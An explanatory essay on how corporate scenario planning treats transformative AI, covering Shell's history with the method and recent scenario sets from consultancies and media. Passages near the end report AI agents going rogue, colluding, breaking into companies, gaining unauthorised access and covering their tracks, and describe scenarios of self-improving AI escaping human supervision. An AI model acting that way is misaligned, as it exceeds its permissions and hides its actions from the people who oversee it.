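# What Corporate Scenario Planning Gets Right and Wrong about Transformative AI

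## Scenario planning and transformative AI: the basic ideas

Scenario planning is a method for preparing an organisation for a future that nobody can predict. A planning team writes a few different stories about how the world around the organisation might develop, then checks how the organisation's plans would fare in each. Military planners took up the method in the 1950s and oil companies around 1970. Consultancies, business schools and corporate strategy teams now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) and publish scenarios to help executives decide what to buy, whom to hire and where to invest.

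*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could go badly wrong, worry about dangers that extend well beyond any one firm's finances. AI systems might act in ways nobody intends or permits, with no ready way to correct or stop them (*loss of control*). People might use AI to cause harm deliberately, for example in cyberattacks (*misuse*). A few people, firms or states might gain power over others that ordinary checks can no longer limit (*concentration of power*). How fully corporate scenarios cover these dangers depends partly on the planning method, what its inventors wanted from it, and whom they worked for.

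### What counts as a scenario

A scenario is a coherent story of one possible future. Planners use it to test their plans and usually attach no probability to it. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) collects the tests that practitioners apply to scenarios. A scenario must be plausible, meaning that it could happen, however unlikely it is. Its parts must fit together. It must bear on the decision at hand and challenge what the organisation already expects. The scenarios in a set must also differ in structure, so a base case with a slightly better and a slightly worse version fails.

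A forecast is a claim about the future, stated with a probability or a range, that can be checked against what happens. Pierre Wack, who made scenarios famous at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, distrusted forecasts. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) wrote that they are reasonably accurate more often than not, and that this makes them dangerous. He argued that forecasters assume tomorrow will be much like today, so they miss the major shifts, when a company needs them most. In the summer of 1981, for instance, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that American output would grow by 2.1 percent in 1982, but it fell by 1.8 percent. A scenario team would have described both a recession and growth and asked what the company would do in each, but it could not have told the company which to expect.

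In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes one input to a model and records how much the result changes. An airline might recompute its profit at three different fuel prices. Because the rest of the model stays the same, the analyst learns nothing about what happens if the model no longer holds. Wack complained that most corporate scenarios were little better. A company that wrote one scenario with oil at $20 a barrel and another with oil at $40 had only put numbers on an uncertainty everybody could already see.

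In a wargame, people play rivals and allies and take turns making decisions. A scenario often supplies the opening situation, but the players' moves determine what happens next, and the result may surprise whoever wrote the opening. Different players might produce a different story.

### The method, step by step

Companies usually build scenarios in a workshop, where a small group of experts picks the forces that matter and writes three to five stories. For example, a hypothetical ferry company that runs two ageing boats between the mainland and a small island might hold such a workshop.

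The team starts from a *focal question* about a decision that somebody has to make. Here the question is whether to order one large new ferry, which would take three years to build and sail for thirty. A broad question such as "What is the future of sea transport?" would lead to stories with no bearing on anything the directors can do.

Next the team lists the *driving forces*, the things that could change the answer: the island's population, summer visitors, fuel prices, wages, interest rates, and a bridge that the regional government has talked about for years. Some facts are already fixed and belong in every story. Both boats, for example, lose their safety certificates in six years, whatever else happens. Wack called these *predetermined elements*, events that have already happened (or almost certainly will) but whose consequences are still to come. When heavy monsoon rain falls on the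 upper Ganges, he wrote, an observer knows that the water will reach Rishikesh within two days and Allahabad three or four days later.

The team then scores each remaining force on its importance to the decision and its uncertainty. Fuel prices are very uncertain, but this company can pass them on in its fares, so they rank low on importance. The bridge and the number of year-round residents rank high on both, which makes each a *critical uncertainty*, a factor that matters greatly to the outcome and whose direction is unknown. The team takes two extremes of each and combines them in a *two-by-two matrix*, which gives four scenarios.

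| | Year-round population grows | Year-round population shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| **Bridge opens in year ten** | "Suburb": commuters drive, the boats carry some freight | "Day trip": summer coaches cross the bridge, the boats lie idle |
| **No bridge** | "Full boats": queues at the slipway all year | "Lifeline": few passengers, a public subsidy |

The team then has to write up each cell as a *narrative* with causes and dates. In "Suburb", remote workers buy houses, the new residents press for the bridge, the government funds it in year four, and it opens in year ten. Writing this out shows that population and the bridge are not independent, which the grid doesn't show. A growing island has more voters and more traffic to justify the cost. "Day trip" is therefore hard to make plausible, and the team may have to drop it or find another reason for the bridge.

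The directors can now test their plan against the four scenarios. The large ferry pays off only in "Full boats". In "Suburb", the company would owe decades of loan payments on a nearly empty ship. Two smaller second-hand boats would earn less in the best case, but the company could sell them if the bridge were built. A *no-regret move* is an action expected to be worthwhile in every scenario. New propellers that save enough fuel to repay their cost within two years would qualify, because the old boats will sail for at least that long in all four scenarios.

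Finally, the team chooses *signposts*, observable events that would suggest one scenario is becoming more likely. Test drilling in the strait would suggest that a bridge is coming, and school enrolment each September would show whether the population is growing or shrinking. A signpost is of little use unless the team also decides in advance how to respond to it. For example, the company could decide that once drilling starts, it will not buy any ship it cannot resell.

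The grid can leave out important events. In the ferry example, a serious accident at sea fits neither axis. It could happen in any of the four stories, but it will be left out of all of them unless someone in the workshop insists on including it. Wack's early scenarios at Shell's French subsidiary came from such a grid, which crossed large or small supplies of natural gas with a liberalised or unchanged French oil regime. He wrote that they produced a set of "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions". He learned more by studying how the uncertainties affected one another, because that showed him which outcomes were impossible and which were inevitable.

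### Kahn, Wack and the oil shock

Fosbrook, in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, traces the technique back to American thermonuclear defence projects after the Second World War. The best-known author of scenarios on those projects was Herman Kahn, a physicist and nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US military. Kahn left in 1961 and set up the Hudson Institute to sell such methods to corporations, and Shell was an early client (Turnbull, *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, 2022). Ted Newland, a Shell executive, worked with the institute from the late 1960s. Wack joined Shell's planning group in London in 1971.

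At that time, Shell planned with a forecasting system that looked six years ahead and assumed that existing trends would continue. Wack's first four London scenarios, in 1971, were respectable, but the directors could not use them. So his team studied the oil-exporting countries one at a time, asking how much oil each had and how much more money it could usefully spend. Wack concluded that no country had both ample reserves and ample use for the income. Saudi Arabia could pump far more oil but had no good reason to, so supply would tighten whatever the consuming countries did.

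In September 1972 the team showed top management a family of scenarios in which oil supply broke down around 1975. The team also wrote a second family, in which all went well, to show managers how much would have to go right. One of these needed three miracles at once. The breakdown came early, when exporters imposed an embargo during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, and the price of oil quadrupled.

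This episode made the method's reputation. Shell (2013) credits the 1973 scenarios with financial gains "running into the billions of dollars" from refineries and installations that it sold or chose not to replace. But Wack wrote that in the months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were really acting on them.

Michael Jefferson, who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974 and sat in the scenario group, disputes much more. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, notes that the highest price in the January 1973 scenario book was $6.15 a barrel, in a story called "Energy Crisis". He had earlier given Shell's chairman a guess of $10 to $12. In his account, Wack and Newland were incorrigible optimists who paid too little attention to growing instability in the Middle East before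 the fall of the Shah of Iran, and who prepared too late for the price collapse of the 1980s. He also objects to the legend of a lone visionary, quoting a 2011 email in which the former head of the planning group wrote that it "was not a one man show". Some of the advice was also expensive. Early scenarios that favoured nuclear power led Shell to buy half of the reactor company Gulf General Atomics in 1973, a stake it gave up in 1981.

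Jefferson is not neutral, since many of the good guesses in his account are his own, but the price figures come from dated company documents. They show that the planners saw a disruption coming but got its size wrong by roughly half. Jefferson does not dismiss the method, and says the scenarios did influence decisions in refining and chemicals, mainly by curbing unfounded enthusiasm for heavy investment.

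Historians have debated the same question using archives. Fosbrook doubts that the scenarios changed Shell's operations much and thinks the story is largely a product of business schools. Turnbull replies that Wack's papers do show an influence on the company, and adds that Shell used the scenarios to try to discourage the British government from nationalising more of the oil industry. Jenny Andersson's *Ghost in a Shell* (2021) goes further, describing the scenarios as a way to persuade Western governments and publics that multinational oil companies had a lasting role. If that is right, Shell's widely admired scenarios were also a form of lobbying, and readers of any company's scenarios have reason to ask what the company wants them to fear.

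### Transformative AI, AGI, developers and deployers

The term *transformative AI* goes back to Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who in 2016 described AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition is based on effects, a system could meet it without resembling a human mind. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is defined by ability, and usually refers to AI that matches people at most or all cognitive work. Published definitions of AGI differ, and the one a planner picks partly determines what the scenarios will contain.

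Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) set out several definitions of AGI in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study. They adopt one close to the wording of OpenAI's charter, which describes systems that do most of the work people are paid for, in many different fields, at least as well as people do. Another definition requires autonomy, meaning that an AGI can form complex goals and pursue them in many domains without people specifying how.

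Suppose an insurer plans with the economic definition. Its scenarios will cover the cost of handling claims, the number of staff and the price at which rivals can sell a policy, most of which it can track in ordinary business figures. With the autonomy definition, it also has to consider what the system does when nobody is directing it, who can stop it, and who pays for the damage. As Sarma and colleagues note, a system could count as AGI in the economic sense and still lack the independent pursuit of goals that raises safety concerns. A team that adopts the economic definition can therefore overlook loss of control before it has even chosen the axes for its scenarios. Planning only for AGI can also miss risks, because a system may be dangerous in cyberattacks or biology while falling short of AGI on any definition.

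Forecast dates also depend on the definition. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to adopt the machines, the median date was 2116. By early 2026, users of the forecasting platform Metaculus expected AGI around 2033, though the criteria were less demanding than many definitions. In RAND's 2024 wargames, participants' policy advice varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

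A *frontier system* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, though it may stay one only briefly. Between 17 November and 11 December 2025, xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a major model, and each model briefly led the capability benchmarks before the next one overtook it. A *developer* builds and trains a frontier system, and a *deployer* uses one in its own business. A bank that has a purchased model answer customers' letters is a deployer, while Google is both a developer and a deployer.

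The distinction matters for planning because, as Sarma and colleagues stress, an ability first exists inside the company that created it, then enters widely used products, and later shows up in productivity or employment. A developer may have to deal with a dangerous ability before any customer has access to it. The bank's scenarios can reasonably begin when the product goes on sale, but a developer that starts there leaves out a stage when only it can act.

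### Who writes about AI's future, and for whom

Relevance, one of the standard tests of a scenario, depends on the reader. Abdelwahed and colleagues say it is judged against the concerns of the organisation that will use the scenario. A set written for executives can therefore pass the test even if none of its scenarios involves harm to people outside the firm.

Consultancies, business schools and in-house strategy teams produce corporate foresight for executives, who control budgets, answer to owners and want to know what to do in the next few years. *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2025) reports that their demand for it is growing, and attributes this to anxiety about economic, geopolitical and technological uncertainty.

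Government foresight is for ministers, officials and security planners, who are also accountable for harm that no company would record in its accounts. They routinely prepare for events they think improbable. Sarma and colleagues, whose main recommendations are for US agencies, Congress and the national security community, cite a crisis over Taiwan as an example and want officials to plan for AI in the same way.

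Forecasters, such as Metaculus users and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled amateurs, make numerical predictions that can be checked against what happens. Research funders, investors and officials read these forecasts. Sarma and colleagues say officials have not made much use of them, partly because knowing that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening does not help them judge whether a given policy would change that chance.

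Safety researchers work in universities, at the companies that develop frontier systems, and in non-profit organisations that test those systems, such as METR and Apollo Research. They write for the developers, who can change a system or hold it back, and for governments, which could compel developers to do so. Many also write for the public. Most focus on the few companies that build frontier systems, whereas most readers of corporate scenarios run companies that buy those systems.

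## What the corporate scenarios for AI say

Executives who buy AI rather than build it mostly want to know what it will do to their staff, their costs and their competitors. Most of the scenario sets that consultancies, business schools and business media published in 2025 and 2026 start from those questions. Some sets vary the speed of AI progress, others vary how firms use AI, and a few leave open whether people will stay in control of it.

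### Jobs and skills

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) describes how AI and workers' skills could change employment by 2030. The Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders, developed the scenarios in workshops and consultations with corporate chief strategy officers. The scenarios differ on two axes. AI advancement, meaning the pace and scale of progress in what AI can do and how independently it can do it, is either exponential or incremental. Workforce readiness, meaning how many workers have the skills to use AI, is either widespread or limited.

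In "Supercharged Progress", AI improves exponentially and workers keep up. The world economy grows by nearly 10 percent a year, and AGI comes much closer. Many occupations disappear, and some of the remaining workers supervise hundreds of "digital employees". Workers with AI skills earn a large premium, but wages plummet across most sectors, even though growth is the highest of the four scenarios.

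"The Age of Displacement" combines the same fast progress with a shortage of skilled workers. Firms that cannot find trained staff automate instead, and technology's share of all work tasks rises from 22 percent in 2025 to more than half. Unemployment spikes and tax revenue shrinks. Some firms let AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) make decisions with little or no human oversight. A handful of companies own the leading models, the computing power and the data, and this concentration of power goes beyond a large market share to give them "unchecked influence in the global economy".

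AI improves only gradually in the other two futures. In "Co-Pilot Economy", an investment bubble bursts in the mid-2020s, but widespread training lets people and AI work well together. People keep the decision-making roles, and productivity rises steadily. In "Stalled Progress", few workers have the skills to use AI, and its limitations frustrate the firms that bought it. A few leading firms gain, while the rest automate routine tasks and get little else out of it.

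The Forum lists the top risks in each future. For "Supercharged Progress" they include strained power grids and weakening control over AI agents. For "The Age of Displacement" they include a lack of oversight, disinformation, the collapse of social safety nets, and a few technology platforms and governments holding too much power. The list for "Co-Pilot Economy" begins with firms relying so heavily on AI that human judgement weakens, and the one for "Stalled Progress" begins with firms investing too much in AI that returns too little.

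The advice for individual futures is fairly specific. A firm in "The Age of Displacement" should avoid depending on a single AI provider, for instance, and should set up rules that keep people in charge of critical processes. Neither point is among the nine no-regret moves that the Forum recommends for all four futures:

- Start with small, low-risk experiments and scale up the ones that work.
- Plan technology and talent together.
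- Invest in human-AI collaboration and in workflows that use agents.
- Invest in data governance and infrastructure.
- Anticipate which skills the firm will need.
- Build a culture that trusts new technology, with ethical guardrails and transparency.
- Prepare for effects that differ between occupations, tasks and markets.
- Have older workers learn about AI from younger ones.
- Work with partners such as universities, start-ups and suppliers.

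Most of these no-regret moves are so general that hardly any company would plan to do the opposite, which makes them safe but not very informative. The third is also doubtful, because a company that invested heavily in agent workflows could well regret it in "Stalled Progress", where overcommitment to AI is the first risk listed.

The same paper reports results from a survey of more than 10,000 executives around the world. About 54 percent expected AI to displace a large number of existing jobs, and about 24 percent expected it to create a large number of new ones. Nearly 45 percent expected higher profit margins, but only 12 percent expected higher wages. Executives therefore expected gains for firms' owners far more often than for employees. The survey dates from 2024, before most firms had any experience with agents, so it is a poor guide to what executives think of the futures in the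 paper.

The consultancy McKinsey's scenarios also focus on work. Its report *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025) has scenarios that differ in how much automation firms adopt. In the midpoint scenario, the McKinsey Global Institute estimates that AI agents and robots could generate about $2.9 trillion a year in economic value in the United States by 2030. The institute thinks this depends less on new breakthroughs than on how organisations redesign work. McKinsey's *Skills reset for the AI age* describes an index of how exposed each skill is to automation over the next five years under different rates of adoption. Skills that involve dealing with people are the least exposed, and routine and manual skills are the most exposed. If only the rate of adoption changes between scenarios, the exercise is closer to a sensitivity analysis than to scenario planning as Wack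 understood it. It shows a company how the results change if automation goes faster or slower, but includes no scenario in which automation goes wrong.

Even scenarios written for risk managers focus on jobs. *AI will Transform the Future* (Ingram, 2026) describes four futures in a newsletter of the Society of Actuaries, the professional body for people who calculate insurance and pension risks. The main driver of all four is AI's effect on total employment over the next five to ten years.

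### How firms use AI

*Unlocking Possibilities*, by the accounting and consulting firm EY, one of the largest in its field, describes four futures for 2030. EY drew them from current signals and trends and does not name the axes along which they differ. In "Growth", AI improves steadily without major breakthroughs. Specialised agents do much of the back-office work in finance, human resources and legal departments, and staff who deal with customers use AI to work faster. In "Transform", AGI arrives. Companies become small and very efficient, and AI platforms are reliable and available to everyone.

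In "Constraint", AI trading systems malfunction and disrupt the markets, and AI makes persistent errors in financial reports and misdiagnoses patients. Companies face new legal liabilities, so they slow down and reassess. In "Collapse", a single company makes a breakthrough and comes to dominate AI, which lets it reshape every industry that depends on knowledge work. Despite its name, the scenario describes extreme market concentration. EY offers companies commercial advice for it: develop strengths that complement the dominant platform, protect their data and intellectual property, and rely less on one provider.

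EY's advice consists of questions for executives and lists of traits that successful firms will have. For "Constraint", the questions include how the firm evaluates AI's reliability and learns from errors, and the traits include clear human oversight and a preference for reliability over speed. These precautions are sensible in all four futures, including "Transform", where AI takes over the most work, but for that scenario EY asks mainly about investment, business models and competitors.

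EY also polled its readers on which future they expected, and at first about half chose "Growth". The Information, a technology news site, surveyed 261 of its readers in more detail in March and April 2025 for *Four AI futures for enterprise tech* (2025). They rated each future separately, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| EY future | Likely or very likely within 12 months | Company prepared or well prepared |
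|---|---|---|
| Growth | 72% | 63% |
| Transform | 40% | 38% |
| Constraint | 15% | 28% |
| Collapse | 22% | 26% |

Fifty-five percent expected that in three years AI would have reinvented businesses and their workforces. Few readers had prepared for the two unpleasant futures, and The Information remarked that they did not seem to hope for the best and prepare for the worst. But the respondents are a narrow group. More than a third worked in technology, media or telecommunications, and 48 percent came from companies with revenues under $10 million, much smaller than the typical client of a firm like EY. The survey described "Collapse" as dominance by a small group of AI labs, while EY's own page describes dominance by a single company. A future with several dominant labs is easier to believe in, so the 22 percent may overstate how many would have expected EY's version.

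Deloitte, another large accounting and consulting firm, published a set of scenarios in September 2026 that deals only with AI agents. The scenarios vary along two axes. The first is whether organisations treat agents as labour, in which case agents may get employee numbers, positions and defined roles, or as infrastructure that runs largely out of sight, like any other software. The second is whether the gains spread across companies and society or go mainly to early adopters and to hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres.

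In "The colleague machine", organisations treat agents as labour and share the gains widely. People work with a few agents each and prefer simple ones whose work they can follow. In "The output engine", organisations also share the gains widely, but they treat agents as infrastructure and use them for high volumes of routine work. Staff have to check all of it on top of their other duties, and many become exhausted.

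In the other two futures, the gains go to a few. In "The hollowed middle", agents serve as infrastructure and few people oversee them, so mistakes can spread quickly in unexpected ways. Unemployment also weakens demand for what firms sell. In "The first-mover future", companies that adopted agents as labour early have pushed others out of the market. Some employees become "superworkers" who each manage a group of agents and produce as much as a team. Remote workers find it hard to tell which colleagues are human.

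Deloitte gives a signal to watch for each future. One is people holding an agent responsible when they review an incident. Another is approval speed becoming the main measure of performance, because human oversight may then become a rubber stamp. Managers can observe these signals inside their own company, which makes them more useful than most trends reported in the press. However, Deloitte does not tie them to decisions made in advance, such as a limit on the number of agents per supervisor.

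Deloitte's four no-regret priorities are governance, strategy, workforce planning and trust. Under governance, it recommends that companies map where agents work, decide where a human must be accountable and build checkpoints that staff cannot easily bypass. Under strategy, it proposes deliberate friction, so that people step in when a decision has real consequences and not just at final sign-off. Workforce planning means leaving staff enough slack to deal with the unexpected, and trust includes safe ways to report problems with agents. In one of the firm's surveys, nearly 70 percent of respondents called an inability to trust and govern agents a major barrier to getting value from them. In another of its studies, 91 percent of organisations' AI investment went to technology infrastructure and 7 percent to work and people.

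This is the most practical advice in any of the sets, and much of it would also reduce the chance of an agent doing damage unnoticed. The axes are weaker. A critical uncertainty is normally something planners cannot control, but a company can largely decide for itself whether to treat its agents as colleagues or as software. Neither axis covers how capable agents become. An earlier Deloitte set, on generative AI, had an even shorter horizon, ending in 2027.

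The Entrepreneurs' Organization, a network of business founders, does put AI capability on an axis, from today's narrow AI to AGI or even superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The other axis is how widely companies use AI, from limited deployment to "AI everywhere". The horizon is again 2030.

### Growth, climate and energy

PwC, the third large accounting and consulting firm with its own scenarios, linked them to an economic model. *The leader's guide to value in motion* (2025) looks ahead to 2035 and combines two uncertain forces, AI and climate change. The model varies how much AI raises productivity and whether it creates more tasks for people than it takes over. It also varies how quickly countries give up fossil fuels.

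In PwC's "Trust-Based Transformation" scenario, countries agree on global standards, firms use AI responsibly, and decarbonisation moves fast. In "Tense Transition", national and regional interests come first, and people trust technology less. In "Turbulent Times", conflict and distrust are widespread, and AI removes tasks faster than it creates them. PwC's baseline has the world economy growing by 25.8 percent between 2023 and 2035. AI adds 14.7 percentage points to that in the first scenario, 7.7 in the second and 0.8 in the third. PwC then subtracts the value of assets, such as coal plants, that become obsolete as energy systems change, which leaves total growth of 37.2, 31.1 and 24.9 percent.

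On these figures, the best scenario adds about $12 trillion to the world economy in 2035, which PwC estimates would reach $144 trillion instead of $132 trillion. In a press release, PwC compared the resulting rise in annual growth, about one percentage point, to the effect of industrialisation in the 19th century. By that measure, PwC's optimistic future comes close to transformative AI. In the same scenario, PwC's *Envisioning three tomorrows* (2025) puts real earnings in Asia-Pacific and Western Europe 13 to 15 percent above the baseline. In the World Economic Forum's most productive future, wages plummet in most sectors, so the two organisations' best cases differ on whether workers gain at all.

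The precision of PwC's numbers is misleading, because the AI part of the model depends heavily on judgement. *Value in motion*, PwC's methodology paper, describes a simulation of a single company that can be responsible, typical or reckless in its use of AI. PwC then chose the mix of companies for each scenario. About two thirds are fully responsible in "Trust-Based Transformation", and about two thirds do no more than the law requires in "Turbulent Times". PwC based these shares on discussions with its own specialists in responsible AI and AI strategy, not on data. It also set the strength of each link in the model on a rough scale from extra small to extra large, with each size twice the one below.

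PwC's finding that responsible AI use benefits companies partly reflects its own assumptions. PwC also sells AI services, which gives it a commercial interest in that finding. Because the simulated companies do not interact, the model cannot directly show competition pushing a careful company to cut corners. The model does account for the number and severity of AI incidents.

PwC took its estimate of physical climate damage, 6.8 percent of output, from a paper that *Nature* later retracted. PwC applied the estimate equally to every scenario, so correcting it would not change the gaps between scenarios.

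PwC's guide mentions loss of control but sets it aside, arguing that AI does not need to "run amok or take control of humanity" to disappoint. Business leaders need only decide that the risks of relying on it outweigh the gains. That is a fair point about the growth figures. The guide advises companies to reinvent their business models, compete on technology and trust, and look for opportunities that fit each scenario, such as specialised insurance against cyberattacks and social instability in "Turbulent Times". For construction companies, it considers intelligent lighting and recycling building materials to be no-regret moves.

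Shell now includes AI in its energy scenarios. *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026) describes three futures that reach to 2100. In "Archipelagos", countries concentrate on their own security, the world economy grows more slowly, and the planet warms by 2.5°C. In "Surge", an AI boom drives growth, speeds up the production of synthetic fuels and leads private companies to capture and store carbon dioxide sooner. Shell calls these two scenarios exploratory. The third, "Horizon", is normative, meaning that it starts from a chosen outcome, limiting warming to 1.5°C, and works backwards to describe what that would take.

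In Shell's scenarios, AI raises electricity demand through data centres but can also make grids smarter and carbon removal cheaper. Shell says the scenarios should stretch managers to consider "even events that may only be remotely possible", and that investors should not rely on them. AI's role in them is much less extreme, limited to growth, power demand and new fuels. That may be enough for an energy company making decisions about gas fields and wind farms. In all three scenarios, liquefied natural gas, which Shell sells, grows to about 550 million tonnes a year by the end of the decade. Readers may want to keep Shell's commercial interest in mind, given the history of its scenarios as a form of lobbying.

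### Who controls AI, and what follows a disaster

Nextcontinent, a global network of consulting firms, made control the central question. *Nextcontinent* (2026), an article on the trade website Consultancy.uk, describes two axes. One is whether AI stays under human control or becomes autonomous, able to govern and improve itself. The other is whether computing power is in the hands of a few dominant players or spread among many. The four futures are:

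- "Centralised humanist global AI", in which a single worldwide organisation runs AI under strong human supervision and applies it to problems such as climate change.
- "Technocratic AI empire", in which a global AI improves itself and human supervision becomes symbolic.
- "Cultural AIs federation", in which each nation controls its own AI and builds its own values into it.
- "Autonomous decentralised network", in which communities supervise their own AI systems locally, but the systems coordinate among themselves worldwide with no human in the loop.

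The consultants see risks in the first two scenarios. A single worldwide AI could impose one culture's values on everybody, and a self-improving one could follow "a poorly designed initial directive" that nobody can inspect. The second risk is close to what safety researchers call loss of control, which is rarely central to a corporate scenario. The consultants admit that the scenario might seem far-fetched, and Consultancy.uk called it essentially science fiction for now. The advice is thin by comparison. The consultants tell companies to expect their power to depend less on what they sell than on how the dominant AI systems "perceive, trust, and integrate them", which amounts to advice on staying on good terms with AI that nobody supervises.

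By September 2026, writers for executives could draw on real incidents. That month, OpenAI described how its own agents had gone rogue, worked together, broken into another company and covered their tracks. The same week, the news company Axios sent chief executives a brief called *The 4 ways that AI could play out*. Its four scenarios aren't arranged along axes, and they partly overlap. In the first, the optimists are right and AI soon reasons and acts better than people do, so companies have to restructure fast. This is the writer's main assumption.

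The second scenario is a catastrophe. The writer expects "something big and bad" within 18 months, most likely a widespread cyberattack or an engineered virus released deliberately. In the third, politicians turn against AI, either after such an event or because of job losses and unpopular data centres. The evidence includes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would imprison anyone building superintelligence. In the fourth, AI keeps improving, but companies are slow to connect it to their data and security systems.

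Axios is the only one of these publishers to put a deliberate mass attack at the centre of a scenario, and the writer treats it as probable. Nearly all the advice is about communication. The writer advises executives to explain early and often how their company uses AI and guards against harm, so that they can calm staff and defend themselves when the public turns hostile. The brief has no guidance on getting through the attack, such as backups, manual procedures or ways to protect staff from infection, so a company that followed it might still be unable to run its payroll.

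Two months later, *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* (Snyder, 2026) opened with the same kind of incident. Snyder, a senior fellow at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, writes for business leaders and begins with a "blitz" of signals from the previous six months that point in very different directions. The first is the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that had got past their controls. The second is a separate case in which an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access, involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In both, AI systems did things that nobody had permitted, which is half of the definition of loss of control. The World Economic Forum's paper, published in January before either incident, opens with skills and job displacement.

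### What the sets have in common

| Set | What varies | Futures | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | Pace of AI progress; workforce readiness | Supercharged Progress, The Age of Displacement, Co-Pilot Economy, Stalled Progress | 2030 |
| EY | No stated axes | Growth, Transform, Constraint, Collapse | 2030 |
| Deloitte | Agents as labour or infrastructure; gains shared or concentrated | The colleague machine, The output engine, The hollowed middle, The first-mover future | 2030 |
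| PwC | AI's effect on productivity and tasks; response to climate change | Trust-Based Transformation, Tense Transition, Turbulent Times | 2035 |
| Shell | National security, AI boom or climate target as the main driver | Archipelagos, Surge, Horizon | 2100 |
| Nextcontinent | Human control or AI autonomy; computing power centralised or distributed | Centralised humanist global AI, Technocratic AI empire, Cultural AIs federation, Autonomous decentralised network | – |
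| Axios | No stated axes | Optimists are right, catastrophe, shut-it-down politics, messy middle | Catastrophe within 18 months |

Nearly all of these scenario sets are written for companies that deploy AI. The outside experts whom the World Economic Forum thanks work for firms such as Siemens, Volkswagen, Volvo and Repsol, along with a few universities and training companies. None of these organisations develops frontier systems. EY asks how a company can avoid depending on a single AI provider, which is a customer's concern. Shell is a partial exception because it writes for its own managers and the public, but it too uses AI, and it supplies energy to the companies that build it.

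The scenario sets mostly track jobs, productivity, margins and growth. The Forum compares its four futures on eight indicators, including unemployment, consumer confidence, the gap between high and low pay, and the profit margins of large American companies. None of the eight measures accidents, attacks or deaths. The stories do include harm to people outside the firm, but usually for its effect on business. In Deloitte's "The hollowed middle", mass unemployment weakens demand. In the Forum's "Supercharged Progress", the risks of AGI reduce investor confidence. Nextcontinent is again the exception, because its futures are about who governs whom.

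In almost every set of scenarios, AI comes from outside and companies prepare for it. Companies do have some influence. PwC's futures depend on how many companies act responsibly, Deloitte's depend on how companies treat their agents, and EY asks its readers how they can influence which future arrives. But in each case, companies are choosing how to use AI that somebody else has already built and released. That is close to the truth for a bank or a carmaker, which doesn't have much say over how a model is trained. For the few companies that build frontier systems, the pace of AI progress depends partly on their own decisions about what to train, how to test it and when to release it. If a strategy team at one of those companies used the Forum's grid, it would be treating its own plans as a critical uncertainty.

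## Scenarios and probabilities

Apart from a few reader polls and the Axios brief, the corporate scenario sets give no odds. A reader of EY's "Collapse" or the World Economic Forum's "Age of Displacement" cannot tell whether the scenario has a one in three chance of happening or one in fifty. Scenario planners usually leave the odds out on purpose. Many forecasters consider this the method's worst defect, because a company with a limited budget has to decide which dangers deserve the most money.

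### What planners and forecasters disagree about

Scenario planners start from the claim that some events can't be given useful odds. A meteorologist can estimate the chance of rain from thousands of similar days, but nobody in the 1950s had such a record for nuclear war. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) describes how analysts at RAND tried to calculate a nuclear strategy anyway. Their first model did not count pilots' lives, and its solution was a fleet of ageing bombers with no bombs on board, because the United States lacked the fissile material to arm them. Herman Kahn concluded that imagined cases would have to stand in for the missing experience. The same argument applies to transformative AI, which also has no precedent.

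Forecasters reply that people can give useful probabilities for one-off events if the questions are precise. The psychologist Philip Tetlock recruited volunteers for a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, where they answered questions such as whether the euro would fall below $1.20 within a year. The best of them broke each question into parts, looked up how often similar things had happened, and kept revising their estimates. They scored 30 percent better than career CIA analysts who could read classified information.

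But even the best forecasters do little better than guess when they predict three to five years ahead, according to Scoblic and Tetlock. Most corporate AI scenarios are set in 2030 and PwC's in 2035, at or beyond that range. Sarma and colleagues point to a tournament on the risk of human extinction and similar catastrophes, in which skilled forecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured discussion. Forecasters' record on short-term questions is weak evidence that their probabilities for such risks are right.

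The two camps also disagree about how probabilities affect readers. A manager who learns that one scenario has a 60 percent chance may plan for that one and forget the rest. Pierre Wack saw a similar danger in forecasts. Planners are therefore supposed to treat all scenarios in a set as equally plausible, according to Abdelwahed and colleagues.

Forecasters answer that managers use odds whether or not they discuss them. Suppose the ferry company expects its large ship to earn £10 million in "Full boats" and lose £6 million in any other scenario, while two smaller boats would earn £1 million in every scenario. If the directors care only about average profit, the large ship is the better choice only when "Full boats" has a chance above about 44 percent. Directors who order it without discussing the odds are acting as if the chance were at least that high. Planners can fairly reply that a £6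 million loss might bankrupt the company, in which case the directors should avoid the ship even at better odds. But this reply works only because the company has a safe alternative that costs little, and when the safe option is expensive, managers have to judge how likely the danger is.

A wide set of scenarios can also leave a decision maker with nothing to act on. In 2020 RAND published four futures for China in 2050, from "Triumphant" to "Imploding". Scoblic and Tetlock ask how a set that contains rise, fall and everything in between can guide policy. In an interview, *The Only Winning Move* (2020), Scoblic also criticises some planners for talking as though nothing could be known about the future. Wack avoided that mistake, and his claim that Saudi Arabia had no good reason to pump more oil was close to a forecast.

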